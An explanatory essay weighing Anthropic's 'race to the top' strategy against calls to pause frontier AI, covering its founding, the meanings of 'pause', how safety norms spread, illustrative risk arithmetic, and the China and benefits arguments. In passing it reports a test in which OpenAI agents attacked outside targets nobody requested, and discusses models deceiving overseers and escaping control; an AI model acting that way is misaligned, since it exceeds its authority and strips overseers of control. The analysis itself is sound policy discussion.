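# Anthropic's "race to the top" strategy and the case for pausing AI

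## What do Anthropic and the advocates of a pause disagree about?

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence (AI) company in San Francisco that makes the Claude family of AI models and sells them mostly to businesses. It works at the frontier, a term for both the most capable AI models at a given time and the few companies that build them. Anthropic's leaders say that such models could cause a catastrophe, but they build them anyway. They defend this with a strategy they call the "race to the top," arguing that a careful developer among the leaders can set safety norms that its rivals then copy. Their critics answer that a company that describes the danger this way should stop building these models, or do far more to make everyone stop.

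### How Anthropic began

Seven employees left OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, in December 2020 and founded Anthropic the next month. Dario Amodei, who had been OpenAI's vice president of research, became chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei became president. Dario Amodei gave his reasons for leaving in *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, an interview at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. In 2019 and 2020, the group was measuring what researchers now call scaling laws, which describe how a fairly simple algorithm produces models that are better at cognitive tasks across the board when it is given more computation and data. The models they measured cost $1,000 or $10,000 to train. The group forecast that the trend would hold at $1 billion or $10 billion, and Amodei said OpenAI's leaders broadly agreed. But he said those leaders did not take seriously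 the need for great care in building such an important technology, when even its makers cannot fully predict its behavior.

Daniela Amodei said in a Stanford interview, published by McDowell (2026), that the founders were "running towards something", a company with safety and responsibility at the forefront. Her brother Dario was blunter in June 2026, when Business Today (2026) quoted him asking why anyone would argue with people whose vision they don't share and whom they don't trust. These recollections come from people who now compete with OpenAI, so they are better evidence of what the founders set out to do than of how OpenAI behaved.

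The founders' belief in scaling gave them their reason to worry. It also implied that a safety-minded company without enormous sums for computing would soon be studying models well behind the best, so Anthropic had to sell products. The founders made it a public benefit corporation, a legal form that obliges directors to balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose.

### Who the critics are

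The oldest of them is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded it in 2000 to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Within about three years, Yudkowsky had turned it toward getting such an AI to share human values, which the field now calls alignment. MIRI says its efforts failed, that the default outcome is now human extinction, and that "the only reasonable response is to stop AI development altogether" until someone has solved alignment.

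Joep Meindertsma put his job on hold to found PauseAI, a protest movement, in Utrecht in May 2023. Its first action was a demonstration outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. According to PauseAI's *About Us*, its volunteers now have chapters in about a dozen countries. They want to pause frontier AI development until developers can prove that it is safe, and to keep it under democratic control.

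Some former employees and prominent researchers share part of this case without belonging to either group. Jacob Coxon spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and quit in September 2026. The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) quotes Coxon as writing, "Neither company is acting responsibly." In March 2023, Yoshua Bengio, the founder of the Quebec AI institute Mila, signed the best-known call for a pause, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. That call was for a six-month pause, much shorter than the one MIRI wants.

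### What people mean by "pause"

Much of the quarrel comes from people meaning different things by this one word. In its broad sense a pause is a halt to the development of more capable AI models, either for a set time or until stated conditions are met. Within that, it matters a great deal who stops and on what terms:

- A unilateral pause is a pause by one company or country, whatever the others do. Example: Anthropic stops training new Claude models tomorrow, while OpenAI and Google carry on.
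- A conditional pause starts, or continues, only if named rivals also pause. Example: Anthropic promises to stop on the day OpenAI and Google stop, and to resume if either of them does.
- A coordinated pause is one that companies or governments agree on together and can verify. Example: the United States and China sign a treaty against larger training runs and let inspectors into each other's data centers.
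- Pacing, Dario Amodei's term, means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without halting it. Example: a company finishes a model and spends some extra months testing it before using it to build the next one.

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter, brought the word "pause" into public debate. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published it on March 22, 2023, and it has gathered more than 31,000 signatures. The signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The pause was to be coordinated, "public and verifiable," and include all key actors. If the labs could not arrange one quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols. OpenAI had written that "at some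 point" it might be important for the most advanced projects to agree to limit the growth of their computing power, and the signatories replied, "That point is now." No frontier company paused its training as the letter asked.

The open letter asked for less than its reputation suggests. A week later, the Future of Life Institute explained in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it did not mean a ban on all AI research or on products already on the market. MIRI's proposals would also keep existing products, but they have no end date. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, sets out a treaty that would halt dangerous advances and preserve access to current, safe applications. (Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.) The halt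 would last until development could go ahead without the risk of catastrophe, and nobody can say when that would be.

The confusion got worse in June 2026, when Anthropic itself began to use the word "pause". In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and company co-founder Jack Clark reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May. They argued that the trend pointed toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI models repeatedly build more capable ones. They wrote that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". They added that if there were a way to verify it, Anthropic expected that it would slow down or pause, provided the other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

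Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was "urging an industrywide pause". Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* was closer to Anthropic's text in reporting that companies at the frontier should be *ready* to slow down. On the forum LessWrong, Amadori pointed to a post by two colleagues titled "Anthropic did not call for a pause", and accused AI companies of hedging to "play both sides of the PR game".

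The critics are right on the narrow point. Favaro and Clark asked for the means of pausing, and they offered a conditional pause with two hedges: the verification has to exist first, and even then Anthropic only "expects" to take part. The offer still has some value, because it names a circumstance in which the company says it would probably stop, and outsiders can hold it to that. The wording doesn't show whether the hedges are public relations or honest caution.

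In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier companies, including Dario Amodei and Clark, signed a petition that again asked for tools, this time for Washington to back international work on technical and governance tools that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier" as AI development becomes automated (quoted in Willison, 2026). OpenAI, meanwhile, had objected to companies setting the pace at all. In a report released the day before Anthropic's June post, it said that decisions about pace should not rest with "any one lab, company, or special interest group" and that democratic governments must ultimately make the rules (quoted in *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*, The Philadelphia Inquirer).

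In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", but also that this "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". "Infeasible" fits Favaro and Clark's June post well enough, since the verification they had in mind does not exist yet. "Undesirable" is harder to reconcile with it, because they had written that an effective slowdown would likely be a good thing and that the world should be able to pause. Perhaps Amodei had in mind a full stop under present conditions, and they a temporary one under better conditions. In any case, readers can quote Anthropic accurately to argue either that it favors a pause or that it opposes one.

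### What both sides accept

Both sides think the danger is real. In September Amodei listed loss of control over AI systems, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption among the serious risks. He dwelt on an incident that summer in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents, during a test, attacked outside targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet. Favaro and Clark described a future in which small faults in today's models compound as the models build their successors, "until we lose control of them". Coxon went further and said that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

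They also agree that competition makes the risks worse. The signatories of the 2023 letter complained of an "out-of-control race". Amodei says the "race to the bottom", in which each company cuts safety work to keep up, is "very real". Favaro and Clark expect companies and governments to make hard decisions about safety under commercial and geopolitical pressure unless someone builds a way to coordinate.

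Anthropic and the advocates of a pause disagree about how large the danger is and what can reduce it. Amodei rejects the idea that AI is a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds, and thinks people can make the risks very small with the right choices. MIRI can accept that the odds aren't fixed, but it claims that alignment is not on track to be solved before the leading companies succeed, so the kind of careful choices developers now offer won't be enough.

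### The questions that divide them

Anthropic's case for its own existence depends on safety norms spreading to other companies. Dario Amodei told the CFR audience that Anthropic was the first company with a Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its published rules on which safeguards go with which model capabilities, and that the others followed within months. One careful company can lower the risk from everybody's models if its rivals adopt such rules and keep to them when it costs money. But if they publish rules without following them, Anthropic is one more competitor in a race that it calls dangerous.

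Anthropic and the advocates of a pause disagree about whether one is possible. Favaro and Clark think that a meaningful pause would need several well-funded labs, in several countries, to stop under the same conditions and check on one another, and they point out that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo. MIRI's researchers have drafted a treaty to deal with the same obstacle. Part of the disagreement is technical and depends on what inspectors could detect. The rest is political, and the companies can influence it. When the head of a leading lab tells governments that a pause is infeasible, that statement probably makes a pause a little harder to achieve.

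Anthropic and the advocates of a pause also disagree about whether it is permissible to build these systems at the present level of risk. Amodei believes that it is possible to build AI safely and writes that if Anthropic "ever came to believe differently," it "would stop". MIRI thinks Anthropic should stop now. Amodei compares the world with Anthropic to one in which the company doesn't exist and others build AI anyway, and asks which carries less risk. MIRI compares it to a world in which nobody builds superintelligence until they know how to do it safely. Anthropic's work could lower risk in the first comparison and still raise it greatly in the second.

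Answering one of these questions does not settle the others, though people often argue as if it did. Someone could accept that norms spread well and still hold that no company may risk the lives of people who never agreed to it. Someone else could think a worldwide pause is hopeless and still refuse to work at a frontier lab. A person could also think that building AI is permissible and still want a pause, if the extra time would improve safety enough.

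### Timeline

- January 2021: Seven former OpenAI employees found Anthropic.
- March 2023: The Future of Life Institute publishes its open letter for a six-month pause.
- May 2023: Joep Meindertsma founds PauseAI.
- Later in 2023: Anthropic issues its first RSP.
- February 2026: Anthropic revises the RSP.
- June 4, 2026: Favaro and Clark publish Anthropic's post on the option to pause.
- July 2026: More than 1,000 employees of frontier companies sign the petition on pacing.
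- September 12, 2026: Dario Amodei publishes *We Must Pace the Frontier*.
- November 2026: Amodei publishes the second part, with proposals for legislation.
- November 19, 2026: Anthropic's shares begin trading; ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) put the company's value at that day's close at roughly $1.75 trillion.

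## How is the race to the top supposed to work?

Dario Amodei set out the theory most fully in November 2026, in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Amodei starts from the premise that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it. But many companies and countries can build powerful AI, so one company's good choices don't protect anybody from the others' models. The theory is about how one company could change what the others choose. It goes roughly like this:

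1. A company builds frontier models carefully and still succeeds commercially, which shows that care is affordable.
2. It publishes its safety methods and its analyses of the risks.
3. Researchers, customers, journalists and lawmakers come to expect the careful practices, so a rival without them loses something.
4. Rivals adopt the practices, out of self-interest if nothing else.
5. The total risk from everyone's models ends up lower than it would have been if the careful company had never existed.

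Amodei describes the race to the top as "showing by example that responsible practices are possible" and then using "market-like forces" to spread them. He stresses that he doesn't mean racing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI, but some critics think Anthropic is doing that anyway. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a pseudonymous LessWrong post by CA23 (2026), describes the company's "revealed strategy" as racing to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pausing to use its lead for alignment research. That plan requires a large lead, whereas the race to the top requires rivals to notice what Anthropic does and have a reason to copy it.

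In a November 2024 interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, Amodei was already saying that arguing with your boss about safety does less than leaving, doing things your own way and succeeding, because then "people will copy it". He wanted to move the industry to "a better equilibrium", an equilibrium being a situation in which nobody gains by changing course alone. Amodei wants companies to lose ground when they spend less on safety, rather than when they spend more, as happens in a race to the bottom. He added that it doesn't matter who wins such a race, and he counts it as a success if a rival copies a good practice and beats Anthropic because of it.

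### Published techniques

The simplest way to spread a safety method is to publish it. Amodei's standard example is mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internals to work out why it behaves as it does. He told the CFR audience in 2025 that Anthropic had kept a team on this from early on, although it had no commercial value for about four years. He said the company had published all of the work so that others could benefit. He also mentioned constitutional AI, in which developers train a model to follow written principles and so rely less on human feedback.

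A rival that copies such a method gets free research and often a better product. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company's first long statement of its strategy, separated two kinds of safety work. "Alignment capabilities" are methods of making models more helpful, honest and harmless, and Anthropic noted that they are often "pragmatically useful and economically valuable". "Alignment science" checks whether those methods work. Rivals have much more reason to copy the methods than to do the checking, because the main result of finding that a new model deceives people is a later launch.

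So the techniques that spread most easily are probably the ones that would have been profitable anyway. Their spread also has a downside for safety, because a model that follows instructions better is easier to sell, and the sales pay for a bigger model. Anthropic knew about this problem and mentioned a long-running argument over whether reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers, was "really" safety research, given that it also makes money. Anthropic thought it was.

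A rival can also copy a published method badly, because a paper contains only part of the know-how. In the 2024 interview, Amodei said that when Anthropic has an advantage in training, it usually comes from "some boring matter of practice and trade craft" and not from a secret method. He was talking about training in general, but the same is presumably true of safeguards.

None of this requires the publisher to be a business. A university could publish safety methods just as well if it had large enough models to work on.

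### Recruits

Amodei's best example is hiring. He writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom joined because of some responsible or otherwise positive practice, which he calls X. When one of them accepts, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that they "chose Anthropic because of X". After a few people have done this, the other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in X. He compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand. It works implicitly and through many separate decisions, so people underestimate it.

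The mechanism is believable because few people know how to train a frontier model, and a company that keeps losing them over the same problem has a strong motive to fix it. Recruits are also harder to fool than the general public. As Amodei said on the Lex Fridman Podcast, researchers "are sophisticated and they look at substance".

The evidence for it, though, is one chief executive's account of his own hiring, with no figures and no example of what X was. And a company can become "much more interested" in a practice without adopting it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog *Don't Worry About the Vase*, calls the dynamic "cool" but has a worry about it. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that a candidate who wants a job at Anthropic has to fit in there, and citing X is a way to do that, so the rival gets a false impression of how much X matters to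 recruits. Mowshowitz still thinks the effects are usually good, which seems right, since a rival that adopts a good practice because of a mistaken belief has still adopted it. But there would be trouble later if the rival noticed that the practice hadn't won it any recruits.

A rival can also respond by talking about safety without doing more to ensure it. Amodei said in 2024 that one of the questions that led him to leave OpenAI was how safety could be more than "something we say because it helps with recruiting". Competition for recruits gives every company a reason to say it cares about safety. Someone comparing two job offers can read each company's published policy, but can't easily find out whether the safety team gets the computing power it was promised, or who wins when that team objects to a launch.

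Hiring from rivals may also work against the race to the top. Amodei gives some of the credit to people inside rival companies, who responded to Anthropic's RSP by pushing harder for something similar where they worked. When Anthropic hires one of them, the rival has one fewer person pushing. The departure may frighten the rival into doing better, or it may leave the remaining staff less inclined to object. It isn't obvious which effect is larger.

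### Customers and the press

Amodei claims only that there is "sometimes" a similar dynamic here. Businesses want some of what safety research produces, such as a model that does what they ask, doesn't leak their data and doesn't embarrass them in front of customers. A rival that copies those qualities will sell more. Reporters add some pressure, because a company that lacks a practice its competitor has must explain why.

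But customers discourage safeguards that get in their way. In October 2026 Amodei replied publicly to Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, with a list of nine decisions that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially and made AI safer. *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one was a set of biological safeguards so strict that biologists joke about them. Amodei said that rivals sometimes use this strictness as a selling point against Anthropic. The people an engineered virus would kill aren't part of the sale, so the buyer has little reason to pay to protect them. A rival that copied the safeguard would lose a selling point and get almost nothing from customers in return.

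Another example was the delay of the Mythos models, which are especially good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic had them in February 2026 but didn't make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Until then, only a small group of partners working on cyber defense could use them. Amodei thought Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by waiting. A rival that delayed a model in the same way would have to accept a similar loss.

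These sacrifices are decent evidence that Anthropic means what it says, since a company that cared only about appearances would have picked something easier. They are also a reason to expect that market forces alone won't spread such practices far. That matters because companies would probably have adopted practices that require no sacrifice anyway.

### Public analyses of risk

Amodei's third claim is that detailed public analyses of risk improve "the quality of societal oversight". Informed outsiders can then press rivals on safety. For example, if Anthropic publishes how its model behaved when testers tried to get help with a bioweapon, officials and journalists know what to ask every other developer.

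In 2023 Anthropic described a more drastic use for such evidence, in a pessimistic scenario where AI safety turns out to be essentially unsolvable. Anthropic's role would then be to provide as much evidence of this as possible and "sound the alarm", so that the world's institutions could prevent the development of dangerous AI. In that case the publications would work by persuading everybody to stop, rather than by improving practices at rival companies.

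A rival that publishes similar reports gains some credibility with regulators and a say in what a normal report looks like. But a company that describes its model's faults gives useful material to its competitors' sales staff and to anyone who wants to sue. The easiest way to limit that risk is to publish a long report on tests that the company chose, ran and graded itself. A reader who can't check the reports could have trouble telling an honest one about a fairly safe model from a flattering one about a dangerous model.

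Embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with nearly the same access as employees, are meant to help with this. Anthropic has begun working with some, and Amodei wants the law to require them. If rivals let them in too, outsiders could tell real copying from superficial copying much more reliably, though the evaluators would still need permission to publish what they found.

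### Law

Laws can bind a company that doesn't care what recruits or customers think. Amodei includes "advocating carefully for appropriate societal guardrails" in his theory, and in 2024 he listed "surgical regulation" among the ways to align the industry's incentives. Once one company has voluntarily followed a rule and stayed in business, its rivals find it harder to tell legislators that the rule is unworkable.

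Publishing safety policies is a partial example of this. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that some states have recently passed laws requiring AI companies to publish how they handle safety. Amodei says that Anthropic played a key role in one of these, California's SB 53, when AI regulation was very unpopular, and that it argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. (His full reply to Calvin is in Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.) Anthropic's commercial success probably helped. Even CA23, who thinks Anthropic's strategy is deeply flawed, calls such success "extremely useful for policy influence".

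A rival that has already copied an expensive safeguard benefits from a law that requires it of everyone, because competitors can no longer undercut that rival by leaving the safeguard out. Law is therefore the natural remedy for practices that customers don't reward. A rival that hasn't copied the safeguard has the opposite incentive and will tend to lobby against the law. In 2024 Amodei said that Anthropic was the only AI company with a detailed positive view of SB 1047, an earlier California bill, and that Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft were "pretty staunchly against" it.

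Compliance can be superficial too. If the law only requires a company to write and publish a safety policy, the company still decides how strict the policy is. American law also has little power over a developer in China.

### Why be at the frontier?

Anthropic has given two main reasons for building frontier models itself, and they support different things. The older one is about research. Anthropic argued in 2023 that large models are qualitatively different from small ones, sometimes changing suddenly and unpredictably as they grow, and gave four more specific reasons why safety researchers need them:

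- Many of the most serious problems might arise only in systems near human level, and it is hard to make progress on them without such systems.
- Some safety methods work only on large models. Constitutional AI is one, and another is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge.
- The worry is about future models, so researchers have to see how their methods hold up as models grow.
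- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, only work on large models is likely to produce compelling evidence of it.

This is a good argument for access to models near the frontier, which doesn't require owning the best one. Anthropic said it feared that safety-minded researchers would only ever work with systems "far behind the frontier", and its early conduct fitted the modest aim of staying near the frontier. It trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022, kept it for safety research, and began to release it once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. It also said that it generally didn't publish work on capabilities, to avoid speeding up progress. Amodei told CFR that the delay, just before ChatGPT came out, was roughly six months, and that Anthropic wasn't sure it wanted to be the company to "kick off a race".

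Access doesn't strictly require having your own company, either, since an embedded evaluator at OpenAI could study OpenAI's best models. Anthropic would answer that studying them isn't enough. In 2023 it wrote that somebody also has to build an organization that can quickly put the latest safety research into real systems, which an embedded evaluator can't do.

The other reason is influence over rivals, and this is the one that favors being ahead. Amodei told Calvin that the forces behind the race to the top are "hugely more effective" when the company is at the frontier. The most sought-after researchers want to work on the strongest models, and customers want to buy them. If Anthropic had excellent safeguards but a mediocre model, its rivals could blame the safeguards for the model's mediocrity.

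In a footnote to the November essay, however, Amodei concedes that the race to the top still works "to some extent" for a company that isn't leading, though not "quite as powerfully". He also concedes that being ahead "accelerates the field".

The footnote is hard to reconcile with "hugely more effective", and even harder to reconcile with a comment that Calvin attributes to Anthropic, "you can't do safety from second place". (Amodei admitted that this could have been handled better.) Perhaps the pull is strong for any company in the leading group and much weaker for companies below it. But then Anthropic could do most of its good from a close second place, and it would need a separate argument for being first.

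Shaya Zarkesh, a researcher who left Anthropic in the late summer of 2026, writes in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026) that the company was at first unsure whether to work on capabilities at all, then wanted to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and finally came to see pushing toward recursive self-improvement as desirable. Zarkesh attributes this change to the belief that Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good. Zarkesh argues that this belief creates an altruistic case for keeping the company ahead, which makes compromises on safety easier to justify. It also gives the company "an institutional incentive to maintain a pessimistic view of its competitors' intentions", which reinforces the belief.

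Such pessimism could damage the race to the top. EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026) reports Zarkesh's view that Anthropic's example may have little effect on other labs without trust and cooperation. His claim seems too strong for hiring, where a rival can dislike Anthropic and still fear losing staff to it. The claim is more convincing for anything the companies have to do together, such as agreeing on shared tests or a common way to slow down.

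### An illustrative calculation

Some simple arithmetic, with invented numbers, shows what Amodei's concessions imply. Suppose that copying cuts everyone's risk by a share *c*, and that the speed Anthropic adds to the field raises everyone's risk by a share *a*. Then Anthropic's existence multiplies the total risk by

(1 − *c*)(1 + *a*)

The strategy reduces risk only if this is less than 1, which means that *a* must be smaller than *c*/(1 − *c*). With *c* = 10%, the limit is 0.10/0.90, or about 11%. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe would have been 20% without Anthropic, and copying reduces it to 18%. If the added speed then raises it by 5%, to 18.9%, Anthropic has helped. If the added speed instead raises it by 20%, to 21.6%, the world would have been safer without the company.

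The same arithmetic works for the choice between first and second place. Suppose that from second place Anthropic would get *c* = 8% and *a* = 3%, for a factor of about 0.95. In first place it has more pull but also speeds things up more, say *c* = 10% and *a* = 8%, for a factor of about 0.97. On these numbers Anthropic makes the world safer from either position, but more so from second place, so taking the lead was a mistake. If leading doubled the pull to *c* = 20%, the factor would be about 0.86 and taking the lead would be right. So even if Amodei is correct that the world is safer with Anthropic than without it, we can't infer from that how far ahead Anthropic should try to be.

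The formula's biggest omission is who builds the most dangerous system first. In the formula, *c* is an average over all developers, but a careless developer may account for most of the risk. If copying halves the risk at every company that does it, but those companies account for only a tenth of the total risk, then *c* is 5%, and added speed of a little over 5% cancels the gain. This is plausible because the companies readiest to copy a safety practice are likely to be those that were already fairly careful. In October 2026, after holding Mythos back for months, Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. But if a careful company reaches the most dangerous capabilities first and uses the time to build defenses, the average understates the benefit.

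The formula also leaves out timing. A faster race permanently uses up months of preparation, while a company can later drop a practice it copied. Anthropic's own models also add risk, since each additional frontier developer is another place where something can go wrong. The formula counts only risk, whereas Amodei would also count the diseases that faster progress might cure.

### Two races at once

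Mowshowitz's main objection is that Anthropic races to superintelligence *in order to* race to the top, and so draws its rivals into both races. That might be worth it if the standard Anthropic sets were good enough, but Mowshowitz thinks it is "still woefully inadequate". He therefore thinks running both races is not worth it, especially as Amodei admits that a company can race to the top from second place.

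In the calculation, this objection means that *c* differs from one danger to another. If every company copied Anthropic's biological safeguards, the risk of a terrorist getting help from a chatbot might fall a lot. But if nobody knows how to control a system much smarter than its makers, every company could adopt all of Anthropic's practices and the chance of losing control would hardly change. For that danger, *c* would then be close to zero, and almost any added speed would make things worse.

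Amodei could reply that the top isn't a fixed place. Companies that compete on safety will keep improving on one another, and he believes that the right choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it, and that he *has* to assert it, because the strategy makes sense only if "operational excellence" and a moderate amount of caution are enough. (For today's systems, Mowshowitz grants, safeguards do solve most of the problems in practice.)

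Mowshowitz seems to be right that the strategy depends on this. Competition can spread a safety method quickly once somebody finds it, and may encourage companies to spend more on looking for new ones. It can't guarantee that a method for controlling superintelligence exists, or that anyone will find it before companies build a system that needs it, and it leaves them less time to look because it speeds up development.

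## Why do Anthropic's leaders reject a pause?

Pausing work on more capable models is the most direct way to get more time for safety work. Dario Amodei agrees that more time would help a great deal, but in November 2026 he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. On the last point, he added that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

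His view of a pause has changed a lot since 2023, and by December 2026 he relied on only some of these reasons.

### How the position moved

In September 2026, Amodei wrote that pausing had made little sense at the time of the 2023 open letter because nobody had a good use for the extra time. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world and weren't capable of much deception or hacking. He compared working on their alignment to studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria".

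Anthropic sounded more sympathetic to slower AI development in 2023. Two weeks before the open letter, it wrote in *Core views on AI safety* that nobody knew how to train very powerful AI systems to be reliably helpful, honest and harmless. It said it might prefer a transition that took centuries to one that took years or decades, but that it had to prepare for what it expected to happen.

The bacteria comparison is fair for laboratory work, since researchers can't study how a model deceives its overseers until some model can do it. But much of the preparation for a pause doesn't require capable models. In Anthropic's June 2026 post, Favaro and Clark noted that the infrastructure and trust behind earlier arms control regimes took decades to build, and added, "We don't have that long." Governments could have started building both in 2023, even without a six-month pause. Six months wouldn't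 have been enough to finish, but this work would have been at least one good use of the extra time.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay on the dangers of AI, Amodei wanted stronger evidence of imminent danger before anyone took drastic action. By June he thought "the risks are clearly here". In an essay that accompanied Anthropic's legislative proposals, he asked for regulation modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, the American agency that certifies aircraft. Outside testers would examine the most powerful models, and the government could block the release of dangerous ones. He reserved tougher measures for a time when the strongest systems looked less like airplanes and more like "weaponizable nuclear materials". Until then, he wrote, "I don't think we should get ahead of ourselves."

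Favaro and Clark's post from the same month was a little bolder, because they wanted the world to have the option of a pause. They wrote that a single company could stop immediately, but that this "accomplishes much less", since it would change who was in front without starting the wider deliberation the world needs.

Three months later, Amodei wanted the whole industry to slow down. He had changed his mind because AI models had begun to speed up the building of their successors and OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets during a test. He now saw a use for extra time, because current models were "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what makes AI safe or unsafe. He thought even another year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if researchers used it well.

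On December 6, Anthropic's CEO said he would support "a truly global, verifiable pause that included China". He wrote on X, "yes, we should do it", according to The News International's *Anthropic CEO’s global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026). He thought the chances were very low, particularly of keeping such a pause in place for long, "but we should try". He opposed a pause by the United States alone, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). He also thought a global pause could give safety researchers at least an extra year or two.

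The December post makes "undesirable" easier to understand. If a global, verifiable pause is worth having, neither the benefits of AI nor the belief that people can build it safely rules one out. Amodei may have changed his mind within a few weeks, but the simpler explanation is that in November he was thinking of a pause that China wouldn't join. His case against a temporary pause therefore rests almost entirely on China and feasibility.

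### China

Amodei expects powerful AI to determine which countries are strong. In his June essay he imagined a data center holding the equivalent of 100 million geniuses. A government could assign 10 million each to military strategy, drone manufacturing, weapons research, and other work. A country three years behind might be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He also fears that AI could make autocratic repression permanent. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* concludes that democracies "must lead in AI development and deployment", because the countries that lead can shape the rules and norms for these systems.

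Amodei had made a version of this argument in January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised the industry with its models. ArnoldIT's *A Case for Export Controls in the Wake of Deepseek Kerfuffle* (2025) quotes the main passage. Amodei wrote that if China got millions of advanced chips, the world would be "bipolar", with powerful AI in both the US and China. He warned that this balance might not last, because China could direct more of its talent and money to military uses and might then take a commanding lead.

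This is a good argument against a long pause by the United States alone. How long is too long depends on the size of the American lead, and one rough measure of that is how long a Chinese model takes to match an American one. By Anthropic's account, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws about eight months after Anthropic had Mythos, so the lead in this one skill was roughly eight months. If Chinese developers kept working at full speed, a one-year American pause would probably use up all of that lead, but a three-month pause wouldn't.

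Developers outside the United States might slow down during an American pause. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026) lists limits on distillation among the measures that Amodei favors. Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is useful to developers who are behind. If American companies stopped producing stronger models, developers elsewhere would soon have nothing new to distill, so the American lead would shrink by less than the length of the pause, though nobody knows how much less.

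The China argument also depends on the winner staying in control of what it builds. The comparison with the Marines only works if the Marines follow orders. If a superintelligent system escapes its makers' control, it hardly matters which country they live in. Someone who thinks loss of control is unlikely, and Chinese dominance quite likely and terrible, should find Amodei's argument convincing. MIRI expects extinction by default, so it has little reason to care which country builds superintelligence first.

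*A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in *The Cairo Review*, criticizes the belief that whoever first builds something like artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can do) wins the whole competition. If no country gains a decisive advantage by being first, a country loses much less by arriving a year late. Amodei could reply that he never said the first to arrive wins automatically. But his comparison with the swordsmen was about a three-year gap, and we can't infer much from it about a six-month gap.

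Amodei's own forecast is also somewhat at odds with the claim that China won't slow down. AsiaOne reports that in December he called a global slowdown more realistic than a pause, with democracies constraining China and China limiting its own development because AI threatens the Communist Party. If he is right, Beijing has its own reason to slow down. Asked about his comments two days later, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning called for "genuine multilateralism" and better measures to stop AI from getting out of control, without committing China to anything or rejecting a slowdown.

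### The benefits of AI

Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He has personal reasons to care how soon that happens. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei himself survived an early cancer that doctors couldn't have treated fifty years ago. Delaying cures means more people die, and people who want a pause should count those deaths.

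But a temporary pause postpones the benefits rather than destroying them, so the loss has to be weighed against the danger. Suppose that powerful AI would prevent a third of the roughly 60 million deaths that occur each year. A delay of one year would then cost about 20 million lives. There are about 8 billion people alive, so the pause would save more lives than it cost, on average, if it lowered the chance of AI killing everyone by more than

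20 million / 8 billion = 0.25 percentage points.

The one-third figure is invented, but even doubling it would raise the threshold only to half a percentage point. Amodei thinks a year or two of extra time would "greatly reduce" the risk. He meant the risk of something going seriously wrong, which includes disasters far short of extinction, so his estimate doesn't apply directly to this calculation. Still, anyone who holds his views would probably expect a year's delay to pass the test.

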